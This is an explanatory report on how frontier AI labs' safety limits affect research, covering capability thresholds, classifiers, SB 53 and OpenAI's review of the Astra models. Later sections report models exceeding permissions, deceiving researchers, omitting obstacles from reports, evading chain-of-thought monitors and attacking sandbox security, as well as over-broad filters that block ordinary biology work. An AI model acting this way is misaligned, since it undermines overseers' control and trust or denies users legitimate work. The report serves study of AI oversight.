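# Do safety limits on AI suppress useful research, and what do AI labs treat as safety-sensitive work?

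## What is being restricted, and what it means to suppress research

Companies that develop artificial intelligence limit what they build, what they release, what their systems will answer and what they publish. A limit is a safety-motivated restriction when the developer gives preventing harm as a reason for it. Each restriction applies to a capability, which is something an AI system can do, such as write code, design a protein or write fiction. These restrictions can keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. They can also hinder useful research, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about how often that happens and whether the protection is worth it.

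The restrictions that matter most come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab first trains a model on an enormous collection of text, code and images, then trains it further by rewarding it for completing tasks and giving answers that people prefer. After testing the model, the lab sells access to it. The lab usually keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) on its own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, so the lab can refuse a request, hand it to a weaker model or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with a good enough computer can run a copy that no company can withdraw.

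The definition of frontier AI is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold of computing power. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A computing threshold is easier to check but will become outdated, and the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year.

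Access to these models now matters to scientists' work. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the main archive of research on language technology. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Researchers in that field study language models, so the figure is weak evidence about other fields. But scientists and engineers elsewhere also use models to survey literature, write code and design experiments, and the paper cites a finding that authors who use such help publish over 30% more. When access ends, laboratories that have organised their work around a model lose a tool they rely on.

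Much of the difficulty in restricting research comes from dual-use work, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A vaccine designer needs to know how a virus gets into a cell, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more harmful, so their questions can look identical. Restrictions can also fall on safety research, including alignment, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes as making AI systems "behave as intended" and making them "responsive to human oversight". Researchers need access to very capable models to study how they misbehave.

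### Four points at which a limit can act

A developer can limit the building of a capability, its release, its use, or publication about it. These examples are invented:

- Building: a lab cancels a training run that would have taught a model to plan experiments with live viruses.
- Releasing: a lab finishes a model that finds flaws in software and keeps it for its own staff.
- Using: a chemist asks a public model about a toxic compound and gets a refusal.
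- Publishing: a lab discovers a cheaper way to train models and leaves the method out of its paper.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause followed a security incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

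A limit on release mostly leaves the lab's own staff free to work with the model. In AGORA's text of the California law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company can work with a model for months without deploying it. Some company rules also apply during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the lab's published safety rules, a model that crosses one capability threshold needs protections before release, and a model that crosses a higher one needs them during development, regardless of release plans.

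A limit at one point can make a limit at another unnecessary. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with a biology classifier, a smaller AI system that decides whether a request falls in a restricted category. The classifier was very broad and caught harmless questions along with dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, starting broad let the company release the model while it kept working on the safeguard. Whether this suppressed research depends on the comparison. Biologists lost a good deal relative to an unfiltered Fable 5, but they were no worse off than if Anthropic had not released the model, and everyone else gained the use of it. People who argue about suppression rarely say which comparison they have in mind, and this causes a good part of their disagreement.

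### Lost, delayed, moved or worse

Some suppressed research is never done. For example, a doctoral student might give up a project on toxins after repeated refusals and pick an easier topic. If nobody else answers the question about toxins, the loss is whatever the answer would have been worth. Research lost this way is hard to count because it produces no paper and usually no complaint.

Safety limits also delay some research. OpenAI said that stronger security for its training environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August 2026 many of its Astra workloads were still waiting to move into the new environments. The company prioritized safety and alignment work. The harm from a delay depends on what the result would have done in the meantime, which is a lot for a treatment of a fatal disease and close to nothing for many papers.

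Researchers can also switch to a less restricted model. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some cybersecurity researchers were leaving locked-down American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. In these cases the research continues, but researchers have the trouble of switching and may end up with a worse tool. If ill-intentioned users can switch too, the restriction also protects less than it seems to.

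Finally, the research may go ahead but produce worse results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score reflects either a mix of two models or one model with some of the questions missing. This damage is easy to overlook because the study looks complete from outside.

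Researchers also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to safety. Dong and colleagues found that a third of the papers they identified as using a closed model from the three big providers relied on at least one version that the provider had since shut down. In 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can now rerun those experiments through an official service. Providers retire old models largely because running many of them is expensive. Any estimate of how much research safety restrictions suppress has to exclude these losses.

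### A simple expression for the cost of blocked use

For limits on use, a rough estimate needs only three quantities:

cost = N × b × v

N is the number of useful tasks people bring to the model in a given period, and b is the share of those tasks that the restriction blocks. v is the average value lost per blocked task after the person uses the best substitute.

In a hypothetical example, biologists at an institute bring 10,000 useful tasks a month to a model, and a filter blocks 4% of them, or 400. The restricted model would have saved three hours on each blocked task, and the weaker model that answers instead saves two. The difference, v, is one hour, so the institute loses 10,000 × 0.04 × 1 = 400 hours of work a month to the filter. Without a substitute, v would be three hours and the loss would triple.

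Most of the argument is about whether researchers could use other models instead. Dong and colleagues hold that no adequate substitute exists for the leading closed models, and they point to how heavily researchers concentrate on them. This is weak evidence, because it shows which models researchers picked when they had the choice more than which ones they could manage with. In the same data, 53.6% of papers since 2023 used an open-weight model. But the most popular open models were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and may be poor substitutes for a frontier model on hard scientific work.

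An average can also mislead, because a filter that stops one request in a thousand across all users may stop most of a virologist's requests. After Anthropic had narrowed its biology filter, Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* judged Fable 5 not yet usable for professional research or drug development. The amount of lost research therefore has to be estimated separately for each field. N also counts only the tasks that people bring, so when discouraged researchers stop asking, the estimated loss falls while the actual loss rises.

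The expression leaves out the harm that the filter prevents, which needs a separate estimate. It also does not cover training that a lab pauses or findings that a lab withholds.

### Why motives are hard to separate

A single limit can serve safety, competitive, reputational and legal purposes at once. On a help page about Fable, Anthropic groups its filters for biology, distillation and frontier model development together as "safety classifiers". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It can give a dangerous capability to a developer with no safeguards, and it can also let a rival catch up cheaply. A filter against distillation guards against both, and it works the same way whether the company's motive was safety or competition.

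Hidden limits make it harder to judge whether research is being suppressed. Fable 5's limits on help with frontier model development were at first invisible to users, who could not tell a restriction from a poor answer. After objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible.

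Publication has the same problem, and the law permits it. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety documents, but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the reason for each redaction as far as those concerns allow, which gives outsiders some information about what was withheld. Reputational motives are harder to trace. A lab has reason to refuse a question about poisons even when any library holds the answer, because a newspaper would name the lab as the source. Some limits come from outside the lab. Dong and colleagues note that the US government at one point suspended access to Fable.

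Competition can also loosen restrictions. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Whether a limit hinders the company that sets it is weak evidence of the company's motive. OpenAI's pause slowed its own research, which makes commercial advantage a less likely motive, whereas a ban on distillation mainly hampers competitors.

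### The general case for restraint and the case against

The argument for restraint is that safety research takes time, and a developer who cannot slow down cannot wait for it. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from this point in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of models has half as long to contribute to safety research before a more capable one replaces it. They also argue that testing for danger loses much of its value if nobody can act on a bad result.

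Protections outside the labs also take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, companies that make DNA to order can start screening their customers, and power grid operators can repair their software. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that meant slower progress in capabilities.

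But restraint also delays the benefits of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which systems developers build and how they spread impedes beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Carlsmith accepts that even perfectly organised restraint has this drawback, and tries to quantify it. About 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose that safe, vastly superhuman AI would end those deaths and remove the other threats to civilisation, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1% a year. Then a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The conclusion depends heavily on how fast safety research would progress during the delay, which nobody knows.

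Safety research may itself depend on advances in frontier AI, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument on their opponents' behalf before answering it.

Restrictions also become less effective over time. Toner stresses that the hardware needed to reach any fixed level of capability shrinks quickly, often from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping that capability from everyone indefinitely would require ever more surveillance and still work less well. Toner therefore favours short delays and opposes permanent bans, but only where the worry is misuse by people, and the argument does not extend to AI systems that escape human control.

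If a careful developer holds back, a careless rival may get there first. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superhuman AI first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing is the better choice if the other country will rush regardless, but if it would go slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few benefits could justify. The argument for rushing therefore depends on correctly predicting what rivals will do, and acting on the prediction that they will rush can help make it true. Carlsmith still regards ceding ground to authoritarian states as a real downside, and thinks advocates of AI safety have been too slow to admit it.

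These arguments are mostly about the pace of AI development as a whole. A filter on one company's biology answers barely affects that pace, and the less careful competitor in that case is an open-weight model that a biologist can download the same day.

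## How work comes to be classed as safety-sensitive

Safety-sensitive work is work that a lab puts under extra rules because it could cause harm or is meant to prevent harm. Depending on the rule, labs classify work by what a model can do, what the work is about, which tools and networks the model can reach, or who is doing the work, so the same project can be safety-sensitive under one rule but not another.

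### By what the model can do

The best-documented rules use capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter protections are required. Each lab sets its own thresholds in its published safety framework. For example, a new OpenAI model crosses the company's High threshold for biology, the lower of two, if tests show that it can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The model then needs safeguards before release.

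The table gives the main thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Lab | Threshold | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
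| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, make a biological threat with no human help |
| OpenAI | Hacking, High | Automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Hacking, Critical | Attack unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal |
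| OpenAI | AI research, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI | AI research, Critical | Work as "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them |
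| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds such weapons back |
| Anthropic | AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds expected harm at severe scale |
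| Google | Hacking | Give enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Google | AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Google | AI research, automation | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

"Counterfactual" assistance and "uplift" both mean help beyond what a person could get anyway, so both depend on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its own with a world without generative AI. With a baseline fixed in the past, a model can cross a threshold by offering help that a biologist could already get from several other models. Google can partly account for this later, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, by considering whether other public models are just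 as capable and less protected.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different labs. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company's framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google's biology and hacking thresholds call for safeguards on use only when it releases a model outside the company. For its AI research thresholds, these safeguards also apply to "high-risk internal deployment", but not to further development. The same hacking ability could therefore halt development at OpenAI but only delay a release at Google.

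In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for hacking for the first time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the thresholds may soon change.

Anthropic's AI research threshold is unusual because a company can cross it without any one model doing so. The rate of progress must double, and it must be plausible that automated research, as opposed to extra staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, the computing power for training triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

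On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined unpublished figures from Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that they implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

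When measurements are this close to the threshold, classification takes considerable judgement. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in February that, for an earlier version of the threshold, ruling out that a model had reached it took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Expectations about future models are even harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic withholds some of its forecasts.

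### By subject

A lab has to choose which subjects deserve thresholds at all. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could achieve it with existing tools.
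- The harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

OpenAI lists nuclear weapons among subjects that need more study before it tracks them fully, even though they are obviously dangerous enough to qualify. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives as a reason that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

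OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and its governance framework treat persuasion differently. The *Preparedness Framework* does not track it, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The governance framework includes "harmful manipulation", which covers election interference. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. An OpenAI team studying how well a model changes voters' minds would therefore find its subject on only one of the company's lists. Google has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory.

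Labs also sort individual requests by subject. This is easy, because a classifier can recognise a question about viruses without estimating how much the answer would help an attacker. But it also catches harmless questions on the subject, as Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 did. Anthropic's filter on frontier model development, which is unrelated to weapons, also works by subject.

### By tools and network access

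A model that can only write text has fewer ways to cause damage than the same model with a command line and an internet connection. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave this difference more weight in its rules, including in its August changes to training workloads.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI trains them without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

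Isolation alone had proved insufficient in July. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. If an employee gives a model a command line to tidy up a spreadsheet, the company monitors the session, however harmless the task. A sensitive conversation without tools might get closer scrutiny under rules based on subject than under rules based on access.

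This kind of rule is easier to apply than a capability threshold. An engineer can check whether a machine has an internet connection, whereas nobody can directly observe whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. But the rule covers a lot of ordinary research, since running experiments usually requires tools.

### By a person's duties

Labs also restrict who can see sensitive material. In 2024 Anthropic planned to do this with several clearance levels and permissions for each role. The material included training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run. Under this system, a researcher on the training team might be able to open a document that a colleague studying the model's effects on users could not.

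California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses duties for a different purpose. It defines a group of "covered employees" and protects them from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers, even if the company has broken no law. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

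- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and injury, death or loss of property follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

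A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The definition excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. Outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection either. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear which other staff are covered. On a broad reading, the law covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic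 risk. The courts may have to decide which reading applies. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow".

Employees outside the group are still protected when they report a violation of the law, such as a misleading safety statement or a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. But if an engineer who works on making training faster notices a model behaving dangerously, and the company has broken no law, SB 53 might not protect the engineer for telling the state, although it would protect a colleague on the safety team.

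### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work. Such a policy requires someone to decide which projects count as safety or alignment work. That decision also affects funding and which researchers governments consult as experts.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice the field often works with a narrower idea. Researchers speak as if safety were about catastrophes from future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, and so marginalize work on bias, misinformation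 and privacy.

Their argument for the broader definition rests more on its usefulness than on how people currently use the word. They think the definition explains what work on bioterrorism and work on algorithmic discrimination have in common, and encourages funders and governments to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. They conclude that researchers on social harms should have a place in political discussions of AI safety.

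This definition works well for deciding which harms should count. It does much less to separate safety research from capability research, because a project can aim to reduce harm and also make models more capable. Aims are also hard to verify, and a team that wants to keep its computers during a pause has a reason to describe its work as safety research.

Richard Ren and colleagues looked at results instead of aims in their 2024 study *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to one number for general capability. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks.

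A small invented example shows how such a comparison works. Five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test. The rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Two models differ by one place each, so the sum is 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A score near 1 suggests that a lab could do well on the safety test simply by building a more capable model. If the safety ranking were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the sum would be 26 and r would be −0.3, so greater capability would not bring a better score.

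Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The correlation was much weaker for others, such as tests of bias and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for weapons, because they knew more. The researchers recommended that safety work focus on goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

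A safety problem can be important even when the correlation is high. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes harms fewer patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. But a high correlation suggests that ordinary progress may bring the benefit without a special safety effort. The study compared models that existed by 2024 and graded benchmarks rather than research projects, so a manager in 2026 cannot use it to determine whether a particular project will speed up training.

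### Three borderline cases

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to understand how it arrives at its answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include this work in safety research because it makes models easier to predict and steer. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception discovers that a fifth of a model's calculations never affect the result. Engineers remove them, and the next model is a fifth cheaper to train. The project was safety research if classed by its aim, but capability research if classed by its main result.

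The thresholds do not settle the matter. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement measures how much models help with research, and here people made the discovery. Anthropic's threshold depends on both the overall pace of progress, to which the saving would contribute, and how much of the acceleration comes from automation. The same saving would be stronger evidence that Anthropic had crossed its threshold if a team of AI agents had found the waste.

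In preference tuning, developers train a model to give answers that human or AI raters prefer. This can teach a model not to explain how to make nerve gas, or it can improve the model's coding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list preference tuning among methods for preventing harm, but by their own definition only the first use clearly qualifies. Many training runs do both, and there is no obvious way to divide the computing time between them.

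A rule based on training method avoids the question of purpose, but it can treat similar work differently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Preference tuning by reinforcement learning would need this documentation even if its only purpose were to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Read literally, the proposal would not cover tuning a model directly on examples of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning, even when the resulting model behaves in much the same way.

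Testing whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, is safety research by any reasonable account of its aim, but the subject is among the most restricted. A realistic test also needs tools. Google tries to give the models it tests the software and computing power that real users would probably add, since outsiders may work harder than the lab to draw out a dangerous ability. A good test therefore needs some of the access that containment rules limit. After the July incident, OpenAI paused evaluation of its most capable models along with training, which stopped some of the work that a rule based on aims would have protected.

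California's law does not count a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if it happens during a test designed to bring out deception. If the model deceives its developer in ordinary use, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days. An employee who runs such a test is probably a "covered employee" under the law, but a contractor is not.

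## Who decides on a limit, and by what steps

Once a lab has classed a model as dangerous, someone has to decide whether to keep training it, let staff use it or sell it. At the frontier labs, that decision rests mostly with the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue. The labs differ in who advises those leaders and who can overrule them.

### From a test result to a release at OpenAI

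OpenAI first tests what a new model can do in biology, hacking and AI research. Staff write up the results in an internal report, and if the model has crossed a threshold, they write another on its safeguards. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from several parts of the company that recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In 2024 the company said the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

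| Who | What they do | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and safety staff | Run the tests and write the reports | Advise |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Advises |
| Leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendations | Can stop it |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees leadership's decisions | Can delay it |
| Outside testers | Examine some models before release | Advise |

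GPT-6 Astra went through this procedure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities. In the company's further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

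OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also tested the models with requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitoring.

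On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that it judged the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published record of the model's tests, followed two days later. It includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. The process took 27 days from the first public warning. The tests gave leadership a lot of evidence, but no score can determine whether a risk is "sufficiently" small.

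### Reviews between stages

OpenAI now also reviews models before they reach the public. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review between each stage and the next, covering both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the release. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, which suggests that some decisions never reach the group.

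Moving a model from research to internal use is a large step because the model gains access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. Before that step, staff test the model's alignment and how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. Since Astra, OpenAI has had an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. Before a public release, the company runs further tests, reviews warnings that its monitors raised during internal use and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

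Emergencies need a faster procedure. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a 35-second stop order for research workloads, which works even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it.

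The advisory group has more power over disclosure. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly decided whether a model could go ahead. The company then reported the decision to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic's described in detail a role like chief risk officer, which is common in other high-risk industries. The officer still works for the company, so this is not independent review.

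At Google, a corporate governance body must find a model's safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google's February 2025 framework listed three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one in the wider company, as examples of bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability. Outsiders could not tell from this list who would make the final decision on a particular model. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in most of the frameworks they examined.

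### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

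Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other measured how it reported its actions. Ray adds that the model went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further directions.

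Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the *Journal* for the claim that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. Gangwar also writes that people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help. That makes the two failures more serious, because a person who isn't watching each step depends on the model to stay within its task and report truthfully.

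Under the framework, leadership would have made the decision, probably after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain's role as spokesperson is not evidence of who decided.

The two evaluations measured alignment. The framework's thresholds are based on capability, but alignment is relevant to the safeguards it requires. For a model with Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI requires protection against criminals who might use it and against harmful actions the model takes on its own. GPT-6.1 was likely at least as good at hacking as its predecessor. If so, a greater tendency to exceed its instructions would have weakened the protection against its own harmful actions.

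On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the two models it released instead. GPT-6.2 Astra is for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol is a more efficient model for everyday work. Both matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

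Leaving obstacles out of a report sounds much like one of the problems behind GPT-6.1's failure. The tests may have differed, and GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller, but OpenAI evidently does not require a new model to be at least as honest as the last one on every measure. OpenAI also based its case for the release on what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that matching scores are reassuring, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. This is a good reason to give less weight to the alignment scores, though it does not show how GPT-6.2 behaves in ordinary use.

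If GPT-6.2 counts as the replacement for GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. For outside researchers, this was a short delay, and they had a close substitute, GPT-6 Astra, in the meantime.

### Two provisions that loosen the limits

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their rules to take account of what less careful competitors do.

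In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could prevent less of it. Before relaxing a requirement, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

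Critics thought the clause would encourage cutting corners. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions".

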